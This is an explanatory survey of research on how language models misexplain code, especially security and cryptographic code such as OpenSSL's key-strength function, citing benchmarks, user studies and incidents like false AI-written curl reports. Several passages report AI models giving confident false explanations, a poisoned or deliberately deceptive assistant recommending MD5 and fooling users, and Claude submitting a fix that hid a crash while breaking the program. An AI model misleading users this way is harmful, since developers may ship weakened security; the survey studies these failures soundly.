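Khatib (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, tested for recall by making small changes to programs' behaviour and checking whether the models' summaries reflected them. Only 49.3 per cent of the summaries of 150 altered samples were accurate. Models often described what the algorithm was meant to do instead of what the altered code did. Some summaries may have been too general to mention a small change, but a reader would still have missed it. OpenSSL's mistaken 7,690-bit threshold was a similarly small departure from what the code was meant to do.

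An experiment on ordinary symbols separates recall from the effect of names more cleanly. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models programs in a small version of C and the exact rules of that language. In some tests they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` meant subtraction and `-` meant addition. `7 + 2` should then produce 5, but a model that uses the usual meaning of `+` will answer 9.

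Accuracy reached 90 per cent under the normal rules but dropped by as much as 40 to 60 points with changed rules and more complex programs. In the programs adapted from human-written code, the researchers had replaced meaningful variable names with random strings, so misleading names cannot explain the errors on those programs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) extended the test to broken programs and found that open coding models also relied heavily on learned patterns when predicting whether a program would run or stop with an error.

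Swapping plus and minus is much stranger than anything in OpenSSL, so these drops do not indicate how often a model would misread real cryptographic code. They do show that a model can apply the familiar rule even when given the correct one.

### Slips in mental arithmetic

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, to work out what 427 Python programs do with various inputs. The models were right 85 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of input. The researchers read the reasoning behind each wrong answer to find where it failed.

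Computation errors were the most common, making up nearly half of the failures on valid inputs. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 and carried the error into later steps. Other errors involved converting numbers into binary, combining them bit by bit and representing fractions. Explaining OpenSSL's function requires all of these skills because the function uses hexadecimal constants, a final `& ~7` and fixed-point values.

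Extreme inputs, such as very large numbers or empty lists, produced nearly twice as many failures as ordinary ones, but the models made computation errors in only about 4 per cent of all runs with valid inputs. The programs averaged only 8 to 12 lines, and longer calculations would give the models more chances to make errors. A calculation tool corrected 58 per cent of the computation errors.

A model can also be imprecise about a constant without being wrong. In Guzmán Lorenzo's experiment, one program used 6.283 for 2π, which is closer to 6.28319. Opus 4.6 kept the shorter value and accurately labelled it as approximately 2π. Similarly, describing OpenSSL's `c1_923` as 1.923 is adequate for anyone who is not tracing rounding errors.

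### Confidence and accuracy

Readers could cope with occasional errors if models sounded less certain when they were more likely to be wrong. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 per cent of the statements it makes with 80 per cent confidence are right. Confidence can mean the probability a model assigns to its own words, or the percentage it gives when asked how sure it is.

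The probabilities a model assigns to its own output are not a dependable guide to whether that output is correct. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), CodeLlama assigned an average probability of 0.962 to each token in the programs it wrote that passed their tests, and 0.956 in those that failed. The averages for the least certain tenth of each program differed more, at 0.703 and 0.651, but the two groups still overlapped heavily. Annotations could have the same problem, because one doubtful number among hundreds of predictable words might barely change the average.

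*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence on general questions averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The models included the small Gemma-3-4B, which was right only 15.7 per cent of the time, so the gap for stronger models may be much smaller. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) may explain why models are overconfident. It found that, in several models, the internal parts that inflate confidence respond to the answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may make this worse.

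*Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores* (Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed, 2024) studied calibration for summaries of code. In its opening example, the model's confidence was 0.82 for a poor summary and 0.81 for a good one. Rescaling changed these scores to 0.42 and 0.87. That would help a reader decide which summary to use, but the method counts a summary as correct if it resembles one a person wrote. The poor summary left out what the developer had considered important, but it said nothing false about the code.

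A false comment can also resemble a human-written one, so even a well-calibrated system of this kind could give it a high score. None of these four studies tested whether models use words such as "probably" more often when their explanations of code are wrong.

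## Studies of security verdicts that are right for the wrong reason

People who ask a model about security code often want a verdict, such as whether a key is strong enough or a function is vulnerable. If the verdict turns out to be correct, they have little reason to question the explanation, even though a model can reach a correct verdict from false premises.

Suppose a user asks whether OpenSSL's function rates a 1,024-bit RSA key at NIST's minimum of 112 bits. A model answers no, because the function rounds 79 down to 72. The verdict is right, but the function rounds 79 up to 80, which is also below 112. The model's explanation leads to a wrong verdict when the user applies it to a 2,000-bit key. The formula gives 108.9, and the user rounds this down to 104 and rejects the key. The function rounds it up to 112, which meets the minimum.

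A test that scores only verdicts would miss a wrong explanation behind a correct verdict. It also gives credit for lucky guesses, because a model that guesses between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable" will be right about half the time on a balanced set, while a guess at the cause of a flaw will usually be wrong.

### A test against verified root causes

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, measured how often models reach the right security verdict for the wrong reason. They used 228 pieces of code, made up of 114 publicly recorded vulnerabilities and the patched version of each. GPT-5 drafted a root cause for each vulnerability from the fix, the bug reports and the developers' discussions. Two of the researchers worked out the causes of 100 vulnerabilities without seeing the drafts, and their conclusions matched the drafts in every case. People decided the cause of the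 other 14, where the evidence had seemed to conflict.

Ten models then examined all 228 pieces of code with two prompts. The basic prompt supplied the code and its surrounding context, and the second also named the type of weakness to look for. Each of the 4,560 outputs gave a verdict and a cause, and GPT-5 compared the stated cause with the verified one.

The models gave the correct verdict 2,394 times (52.5 per cent), barely better than guessing. In 725 of those cases (30.3 per cent), their reasoning was wrong. That share was 34.6 per cent with the basic prompt and 26.1 per cent when the prompt named the weakness. Even Grok-4, one of the strongest models in the test, gave wrong reasoning for 39 of its 128 correct verdicts (30.5 per cent) with the basic prompt.

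The 30.3 per cent figure probably understates the problem for vulnerable code, because it also covers correct verdicts on patched code, where a model that finds nothing wrong has no flaw to explain wrongly. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) flagged over 80 per cent of the vulnerable functions but identified the right cause in under 10 per cent of all the vulnerable functions. At least seven in eight of its correct alarms therefore had the wrong explanation.

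Stronger models also did much worse when they had to identify the cause of a flaw correctly. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had F1 scores of about 60 to 65 per cent for their verdicts alone, but 29 to 50 per cent when a flaw counted as found only if the model explained it correctly. Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and the patched version in fewer than 30 per cent of pairs.

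Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not one of the ten models. It correctly flagged a C function that turns a network connection's address into text. The bug was in a call to `strncpy`, which copies characters from one string to another and here could read past the end of the source. Claude blamed a later call to `sprintf`, which writes formatted text, and praised the `strncpy` call as good practice. A developer who trusted the explanation would probably rewrite the `sprintf` line and leave the bug in place.

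The 30.3 per cent figure depends on GPT-5's decisions, so two researchers checked 400 of them, half matches and half mismatches. GPT-5 was wrong about 9 per cent of the mismatches and 1.5 per cent of the matches. If those error rates also hold among the correct verdicts, correcting for them lowers the figure only slightly, to about 28.6 per cent.

The marking rule may matter more, because GPT-5 counted an explanation as wrong if it was too generic, left out an essential causal link or described a different flaw from the recorded one. Some of the 725 explanations may therefore have been incomplete or about a second, real flaw.

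### Where the reasoning failed

From the outputs they read by hand, Lu and colleagues identified 12 failure modes in four groups:

- looking at code unrelated to the flaw (one mode)
- misreading the code, such as its branches or the path that data takes through it (four modes)
- faulty logic, such as ignoring contrary evidence or mistaking a superficial feature for the cause (four modes)
- problems in the generated text, such as invented variables or far-fetched attacks (three modes)

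GPT-5 then sorted all 2,846 outputs with wrong reasoning by type of error, including those with correct verdicts. Misreadings and faulty logic were the most common errors for every model. Invented details were less common, so checking that every variable in an explanation exists would catch few errors. DeepSeek-V3 ignored contrary evidence in 109 outputs.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the models' reasoning stayed correct after superficial changes to the code. They took 100 small programs from a standard test collection, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, and then renamed variables, added code that never runs and made other changes that preserved the flaw. The table shows F1 scores for reasoning with the basic prompt.

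| Model | Original programs | Altered programs |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Grok-4 | 69.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.8% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.4% | 14.4% |

The average halved, from 53.5 to 26.8 per cent, but fell only from 62.0 to 47.5 per cent when the prompt named the weakness. This fits the experiments on misleading names, though these programs are much simpler than real software.

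### Results from newer models

The models in the main test date from 2025 or earlier. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their patched versions. It counted wrong explanations only among vulnerable functions that a model had correctly flagged, which avoids the problem with patched code. The models received either the function alone or findings from a second model that searched the whole project.

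| Model | Wrong explanations, function only | Wrong explanations, with project search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 42 (26%) | 17 of 53 (32%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 25 of 54 (46%) | 27 of 59 (46%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16 of 39 (41%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |

Searching the project helped every model find more flaws and explain more of them correctly, but most of DeepSeek-V3.2's additional alarms came with wrong explanations. A common mistake was to blame missing input validation regardless of the actual flaw. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations. Two security researchers checked a sample of 50 cases, and one agreed with its grades on 96 per cent of them and the other on 94 per cent.

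*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, October 2026) examines use-after-free errors, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Its opening example is a function that removes an entry from a cache. The function calls `cache_remove`, which deletes the entry's key from an index but does not release the entry's memory. An outdated comment beside the call suggests that `cache_remove` removes the entry itself.

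A model correctly reported a use-after-free but wrongly explained that `cache_remove` releases the entry and the next line uses it. The calling function releases the entry a few lines later and then passes its name to a logging routine. Because the model got both the verdict and the type of flaw right, a test that scored only those would miss the false explanation. Moving the line identified in the explanation above the call to `cache_remove` would not fix the bug.

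Two security experts audited four models' explanations for 64 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. GPT-5.5 did best on verdicts, with 60 per cent correct, but it identified the right type of flaw in only 16 per cent of the vulnerable functions. Depending on the model, 19 to 34 per cent of responses included claims about code or conventions the model had not seen. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 declared a piece of Linux code safe on the grounds that the system always passes it valid data.

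Hu and colleagues say in their abstract that about 60 per cent of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their detailed results do not support this. The closest figure, 61 per cent, is the share of Sonnet 5's claims from outside knowledge that were wrong, and only 44 per cent of its responses made such claims. The published results of the manual audit also don't separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

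A larger automated audit does make that comparison. Six models each recorded their reasoning for roughly 1,600 functions in a fixed format that software could check.

| Error in the record | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete list of variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
| Reference to an undefined path through the code | 23% | 22% |
| Missing step | 31% | 31% |
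| Wrong change in the state of memory or another resource | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict at odds with the recorded reasoning | 64% | 59% |

These percentages are similar across the columns, so a correct verdict was almost no indication of whether the record was sound. They don't measure how often the explanations were wrong, because a model can leave a variable off a list without telling the reader anything false.

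The figures of Lu and colleagues imply that the reasoning was wrong behind about 98 per cent of incorrect verdicts, compared with 30.3 per cent of correct ones. This gap partly reflects their test, which checked whether a model found one known cause of the vulnerability. A model that calls vulnerable code safe cannot have found it. Hu and colleagues, whose results look different, checked whether each recorded step was faithful to the code, and a step can be unfaithful whether the verdict is right or wrong.

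### Explanations that received full marks

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, April 2026) found much better explanations. One person graded 986 explanations from four inexpensive models, giving each up to two points for correctness and two for comprehensiveness. Full marks for correctness required the right type, location and root cause of the flaw. Full marks for comprehensiveness also required a way to exploit or repair it.

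Claude Haiku 4.5 received full marks on both scales in 235 of 251 evaluations (93.6 per cent), compared with 90.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, 88.8 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 81.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. On correctness alone, each model received full marks between 91 and 97 per cent of the time.

| Study | Explanations behind the figure | Grader | Reference | Less than fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
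| Lu and colleagues | Correct verdicts on vulnerable and patched code | GPT-5, with 400 decisions checked by people | Root cause verified by people | 30.3% |
| Sun and Meng | Correctly flagged vulnerable functions | GPT-4.1, with 50 decisions checked by people | Public description, fix and developers' message | 26–55% |
| Lira and colleagues | Vulnerable functions only | One person | Public record of type, affected lines and patch | 3–9% |

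GPT-5 Mini's explanations were fully correct 92 per cent of the time. Those of GPT-5.2, a later model in the same series, were correct 74 per cent of the time when Sun and Meng showed it only the function. This gap is too large to be due to chance, and differences between the models probably explain only part of it.

The graders' standards are a more likely reason. Lira and colleagues' grader compared each explanation with a public record. Lu and colleagues consider such records too brief for judging reasoning, and their own reference explains how the flaw arises. An explanation that blames `sprintf` instead of `strncpy` should lose marks under either scheme, but one that omits a causal link would more easily pass comparison with a short record. Lira and colleagues also used only one grader, so they could not measure how often a second person would have agreed.

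The 251 graded explanations seem to leave out most of the vulnerable functions that GPT-4.1 Mini missed, which fits the paper's description of the explanations as ones for detected vulnerabilities. When it saw only the code, the model called 110 of 451 vulnerable functions safe. A random sample of 251 would include about 61 of these mistakes, but only 22 of the model's explanations lost any marks for correctness. The selection hardly affects Haiku 4.5, which missed only 11 of the 451.

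Lira and colleagues used no patched code, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly on detection. Their test also could not show whether a model would give the same explanation after the flaw was fixed. In the manual audit by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 flagged both the vulnerable and the patched version in 44 per cent of pairs.

Memorisation alone is unlikely to account for the gap. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen these public vulnerabilities in training, but Lu and colleagues drew partly on the same collection. Extra context might explain some of the gap. Lira and colleagues graded explanations of single functions and found that adding the functions a piece of code calls lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's detection rate from 73.8 to 54.0 per cent.

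Nobody has graded the same explanations both ways, so the size of each effect is unknown. The ratings from Lira and colleagues are most relevant to someone who already knows a function is vulnerable and wants to know why. The 30.3 per cent figure is a better guide for someone who does not know whether there is a flaw.

### From memory errors to cryptographic code

Most of this evidence concerns memory errors, which are also common in cryptographic software. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing and Specter, 2021) classed 37.2 per cent of the vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries as memory-safety issues and 27.2 per cent as cryptographic ones. The results on memory errors therefore apply fairly directly to much of such a library, but not to a function like OpenSSL's, which only does arithmetic.

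In the study by Lu and colleagues, the category closest to numerical security formulas is integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for its storage. The models' reasoning about integer overflow was wrong in 55.8 per cent of outputs with either prompt, compared with 62.4 per cent across all categories. These figures include outputs with incorrect verdicts, and the study had only six integer-overflow vulnerabilities, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a model would misexplain a security formula.

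Unlike a memory error, which can crash a program and so help a developer notice a failed fix, a wrong number in cryptographic code often has no visible effect. *AI meets Cryptography 1*, by zkSecurity, a firm that sells an AI auditing tool, describes several such bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental cryptography library.

One bug was in code that splits an RSA signing key among several people. When three people out of five take part, the code has to calculate 120 × 15 / 8 = 225 to combine their partial signatures. It divided 15 by 8 first and dropped the fraction, which gave 120 × 1 = 120. The same code could also overflow with about 21 people. A model that mentioned only the overflow would be right that the code was faulty, but a developer who fixed the overflow by using larger integers would still get 120.

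Another CIRCL bug involved a security parameter, which sets how hard it is to forge a proof. The code read the parameter from the proof, so a forger could set it to 1 and succeed about half the time. An explanation could correctly describe the calculation on every line and still miss that the forger controls the parameter. Sun and Meng found that models did worst on a related kind of problem, where a necessary protection is missing.

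A model can also explain a cryptographic flaw correctly and reach a poor verdict. In CIRCL's code for combining signatures, a model found that a necessary check was missing and named the attack this allowed, but rated the severity as medium, while Cloudflare rated it high. According to zkSecurity, the model lowered the rating because the caller was responsible for the check.

There is some direct evidence on cryptographic flaws, but it comes from older models. *CryptoScope* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 92 pieces of flawed cryptographic code and used a grading model to compare their reasoning with human-written reports. The match rate ranged from 48 per cent for GLM-4-Flash to 76 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. These scores also count flaws that a model missed, so they are not comparable with the 30.3 per cent. The paper reports no human check of the grades.

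Asking more models does not necessarily expose a false explanation. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a search for flaws in OpenSSL with more than 80 AI agents. The agents reported a padding oracle in the code for encrypted messages, which would let an attacker learn about a message from how the program handles altered copies of it. Ten agents assigned to review the claim all endorsed it. The flaw did not exist, and a single test on a compiled copy of OpenSSL refuted the claim.

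## User studies and reported incidents

A false explanation causes harm only when someone acts on it. A test disproved the claim of a padding oracle in OpenSSL, but someone who reads an annotation of the library's strength function may not test it, and could then make several kinds of mistakes.

Suppose the annotation calls the function's result a guaranteed minimum. The function rounds the strength of a 2,000-bit key up to 112 bits, so the reader would wrongly believe that the key has at least 112 bits of strength. If the reader then set a company's minimum key length at 2,000 bits, other people would rely on that mistake.

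A reader can also break a correct line by trying to fix it. A maintainer who believes that the last line rounds down might delete the `+ 4` as a leftover. The function would then round down, and a quick check with a 2,048-bit key would not reveal the change, because the function looks up the result for that length instead of calculating it.

A false comment probably does the most harm when someone copies it into the source file. A comment such as "`log_e`: natural logarithm" would look like the original programmer's note to the next reader. It could also mislead models, as false comments did in the tests by Lam and colleagues.

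### Length, wording and trust

All of this depends on the reader believing the comment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read models' explanations of their answers and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The questions covered academic subjects and trivia, not code. The researchers chose them so that the models' confidence was high for some answers and low for others.

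Participants who saw the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have ranked the right answer higher 75 to 78 per cent of the time. These probabilities were therefore a useful signal of reliability, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

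Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at judging whether they were correct. In one version of the experiment, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of certainty. Confidence rose with each increase in length. If the same is true of code, a full annotation of OpenSSL's function would be more convincing than a one-line summary just because it is longer.

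Participants were also less confident in an explanation that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal probability, they found that participants judged the answers more accurately. Matching wording to probability may work less well for code, since CodeLlama's average probabilities barely separated working programs from faulty ones.

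Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and they agreed with the model 82 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, their answers were right 33 per cent of the time and the model's were right 39 per cent of the time. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, so doubting the model did little to help them avoid its errors.

*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with real code. In it, 34 people with programming experience judged nine proposed changes to a Python project. A model advised them to accept or reject each change, with varying amounts of explanation.

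| What participants saw | Trust, out of 5 | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Advice and review comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Advice, review comments and notes on specific lines | 3.99 | 77.5% |

Participants trusted the most detailed version most but followed its advice less often than the middle version's (77.5 against 89.2 per cent), though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gao and colleagues suggest that the notes on specific lines gave people more to object to. All the comments that disagreed with or doubted the model's reasoning were responses to that version.

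The advice also matched the project's real decision every time, so the experiment can't show whether line-by-line notes help people catch a model's mistakes.

### Assistants rigged to give bad advice

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, asked 76 freelance developers to write code that stores passwords. In three of the four conditions, participants used an imitation of ChatGPT that the researchers had set up to suggest MD5, a hash function that is far too fast to protect passwords against guessing. They tried to counter this advice with security prompts, warnings and official guidelines. Even so, 32 per cent of the participants notified about the insecure advice accepted a weak implementation, wrongly believing it was secure.

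The lab study *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) assigned equal numbers of 30 professional developers to a code-completion tool, a ChatGPT-like code generator or no tool. Those who used the poisoned generator included insecure code more often than the other two groups.

*Are You Sure?* (2026) reports that only 2.7 per cent of 303 people who worked with deceptive AI agents correctly identified the deception, and that experts in the subject were more susceptible than other participants. Deliberate deception is probably harder to detect than an unintended error, but unintended errors can mislead people too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) reports that models sometimes missed subtle signs of phishing, such as a forged web domain, and that their confidently wrong answers affected users' performance.

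None of these experiments measured how many programmers would believe a false explanation of sound code. The MD5 study is closest to the OpenSSL case because its participants had to decide whether a cryptographic choice was strong enough while an assistant recommended a weak one.

### Writing security code with an assistant

In the best-known experiment on security code, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 students and professionals a series of short programming tasks. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, a much older model. The table shows how many answers were fully secure.

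| Task | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

These differences are less certain than they look. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, and three of them (21 per cent) signed a message securely. When Perry and colleagues controlled for programming experience and security training and corrected for multiple tests, the assistant made no statistically significant difference on any single task. With all the tasks combined, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

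The study's findings on confidence are more relevant to explanations. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. One participant received encryption code that produced the ciphertext correctly but did not return the authentication tag, which lets a recipient detect tampering. The assistant's output contained no false statement about the tag, but the participant took the omission to mean that the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code without it.

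Another participant tested the assistant's signing code and submitted it after it passed, although it was insecure. The most common flaw on this task was a poor source of randomness, which would not show up in a test of whether the code can sign a message. Perry and colleagues also found that participants could repeat or magnify security problems by reusing the assistant's output as a new prompt. A false comment copied into source code can mislead the next model in a similar way.

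Later studies have been more favorable to AI assistants. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build a small website with user accounts, using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version (*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*). Among those whose websites worked, the average security score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences were not statistically significant.

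The largest improvement was in password storage, which was insecure in 40.4 per cent of the working websites built without AI, 17.1 per cent of those built with free Gemini and 20 per cent of those built with paid Gemini. More than nine in ten websites in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another site tricks a user's browser into sending a request. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but security experience made no significant difference. One participant reported trusting Gemini's code because they knew too little about security to tell whether it was insecure.

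Telling developers to store passwords securely seems to affect the security of their code more than giving them access to a model. In a 2024 study reported in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 80 freelance developers to write the registration code for a website. They told some to use AI, some to store passwords securely and some to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction. The average security score of the first submissions was 0.3 out of 7 for developers told only to use AI, 4.0 for those told only to store passwords securely and 3.3 for those told to do both. Within most groups, the developers who actually used AI scored higher than those who did not.

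Forty-one developers initially stored passwords as plain text and were asked to make them secure. Six declined to resubmit, including three who were confident that the password was "encrypted". They had only encoded it in Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters that anyone can convert back without a key. Two of these three had not used AI, so people can evidently make this mistake without a model.

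Better models may explain part of the difference between the 2022 results and the later ones, but the tasks and participants also changed. All three studies graded code instead of explanations, so they don't show whether people have become better at spotting a false comment.

### How people check what a model tells them

A reader who understands the code can catch a wrong explanation, but people often struggle to understand code they did not write. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood model-written code in only 52 of 160 attempts, and they did significantly worse when the code contained bugs.

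Programmers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) generally reported understanding generated code less well than code they wrote themselves. Ten of the 35 participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described moving on as soon as the tests passed. Five thought that making mistakes while writing code had helped them learn where to look for errors, practice they would not get if a model wrote the code.

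Asking another model is a quick way to check an explanation, but both models may give the same wrong answer. Students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) kept using information they could not fully process, knowing that it might be wrong. One student who was short of time tried a different model as a check, but the models "kept giving similar answers", which did not solve the student's problem.

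### The Vendetect case

The security firm Trail of Bits makes Vendetect, a program that reports code copied from one repository to another. In the firm's *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, Vendetect's creator describes a developer who used the program to check whether an open-source tool had copied their code. Vendetect crashed and printed a stack trace, a list of the function calls in progress at the time.

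The developer asked Claude for help, and Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself) at the centre of Vendetect's analysis. The diagnosis seemed reasonable because a Python program can crash if a function calls itself too many times. Claude submitted a detailed bug report and a long code change that replaced the recursion with a loop, and expressed no doubt in either.

Vendetect's creator, who had written the function months earlier, reviewed the change and also found the explanation plausible. Claude's change stopped the crash, but Vendetect then produced empty output and failed its unit tests, which check individual parts of the program.

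The reviewer restored the original code, reproduced the crash and found the real cause after some minutes of debugging. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. By default, macOS treats such names as identical, so Git, the program that manages the repository, reported an error. Vendetect passed the error on with a stack trace, which made it look like a fault in Vendetect. The recursive function could never call itself more than a few times, so it had not been at risk. The reviewer kept the function and made the error message clearer.

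Claude's general claim about recursion was true but did not apply to this function. The crash disappeared after the rewrite, which seemed to confirm the diagnosis, but the rewritten function no longer did its job and presumably no longer reached the step that had failed. If the developer had used the changed program without running its tests, they could have mistaken the empty output for a finding that nobody had copied the code.

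In another Trail of Bits example, closer to a security formula, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each translated a one-line C function into Python. The function adds 1 to a whole number. All three models gave the obvious translation and missed a difference between the languages. Python's whole numbers can grow without limit, but C's have a fixed size, and C does not define what happens when a signed number exceeds that size. Someone who explained OpenSSL's C code as ordinary arithmetic would also miss the wrap-around that can turn a negative result into an enormous security strength.

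It is unclear how often AI leads people to accept repairs that only appear to work. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment with 60 developers on "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests but leave a security flaw in place. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, two of the 16 repairs made by hand were fake fixes, and none of the 16 made with GPT-4o mini were. The researchers expect the opposite from the full experiment, and the pilot's numbers are too small to mean much.

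### False vulnerability reports to curl

Programmers also submit model-written explanations as security reports. The project behind curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, often receives them. In May 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the project had received no valid security report made with AI help. According to Slashdot's *Curl Battles Wave of AI-Generated False Vulnerability Reports*, four AI-generated reports had arrived that week. One described an attack using "stream dependency cycles" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and cited things that did not exist.

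Stenberg responded by requiring people to disclose AI use and warning them to expect follow-up questions. According to OSnews, he also said the project would instantly ban anyone who submitted what it considered AI slop.

The people who sent these reports often seem to have believed them. Stenberg writes in the blog post *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that many appeared to think they were helping, so ending the cash rewards might not stop them. Maintainers could also be fooled, at least for a while. LWN reports that Stenberg told an audience he had wasted far too much time on an early AI-written report because of inexperience.

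Stenberg also estimated that one in six security reports used to describe a real flaw, but that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30. The maintainers then had to deal with 19 to 29 false reports for each real flaw, instead of five. False reports delay the whole project because, as he explains in slides for a 2026 talk, security issues take priority over all other work.

The curl project's experience changed when Joshua Rogers sent in a long list of possible problems found with AI-assisted tools. In *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, Willison quotes Stenberg calling them "truly awesome findings". Stenberg had already made 22 fixes and had more than twice as many items left to examine. Most were small bugs, though he thought one or two might be real security flaws. Willison counted 49 completed code changes that credited Rogers's list.

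The list needed sorting, but it was useful because it gave someone who knew the code possible faults to check. Valsorda similarly used Claude Code to help find a bug but discarded its fix. Both cases are good evidence that a model's explanation can lead an expert to a real fault, but they are weaker evidence about readers who cannot check the explanation.

### Lost time and weakened security

The Vendetect diagnosis, the false curl reports and the nonexistent padding oracle in OpenSSL all took up maintainers' time. Only the OpenSSL incident involved a cryptographic library. None of the false explanations in these incidents weakened the security of released software. People in the experiments did make errors that weakened security, accepting MD5 or leaving out an authentication tag, but nobody was relying on the code they wrote.

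Real cases would be hard to notice. Failing tests and empty output exposed the Vendetect error, and curl's maintainers read every report because any one might describe a real flaw. If a company kept 2,048-bit keys for a ten-year secret because a model had misexplained the number 112, the keys would still work normally.

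## Ways to check an explanation against the code

Running the code that rates a key can reveal that an explanation of it was wrong, even though using a weak key will not. Someone who doubts a comment about OpenSSL's strength function can work out what the function would return if the comment were true, then compare that with the actual result. Most of these checks need only a calculator or a few lines of code.

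### Comments as testable claims

Many comments are too vague to check. For example, "This line handles rounding" fits almost any way of rounding. Kang and colleagues had a model rewrite comments in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]", which requires the writer to name an input and a result. The next table applies a similar approach to four invented comments on OpenSSL's function.

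| Comment | Claim that could fail | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The last line handles rounding | When the strength before rounding is 119, the function returns 120 | True |
| `cbrt_scale` corrects the scale of the cube root | 4,096 cubed equals the scale factor squared | True, both are 2^36 |
| Subtracting 4.69 is too minor to affect the result | Without the subtraction, the function still returns 120 for a 2,468-bit key | False, it returns 128 |
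| NIST chose 4.69 to be cautious | None, because no output could contradict it | Needs a document |

Comments about reasons and origins usually end up like the one about NIST's caution. A reader can only look for support in the standard.

### Four checks, cheapest first

The easiest check is to convert the constants from hexadecimal and divide by the scale factor. This catches a wrong value in the explanation, but not a mistake about how the code uses the constant. For example, a comment could give the constant 1.4427 correctly but say that the code multiplies by it to get a natural logarithm, when the code divides by it.

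Print statements show how the numbers change from line to line. For a 2,468-bit modulus, the stored value is 11,952,128 after the cube root, 22,983,900 after multiplying by 1.923 and 21,754,445 after the subtraction. These represent 45.59, 87.68 and 82.99, respectively. Dividing by ln 2 gives 119, which is rounded to 120.

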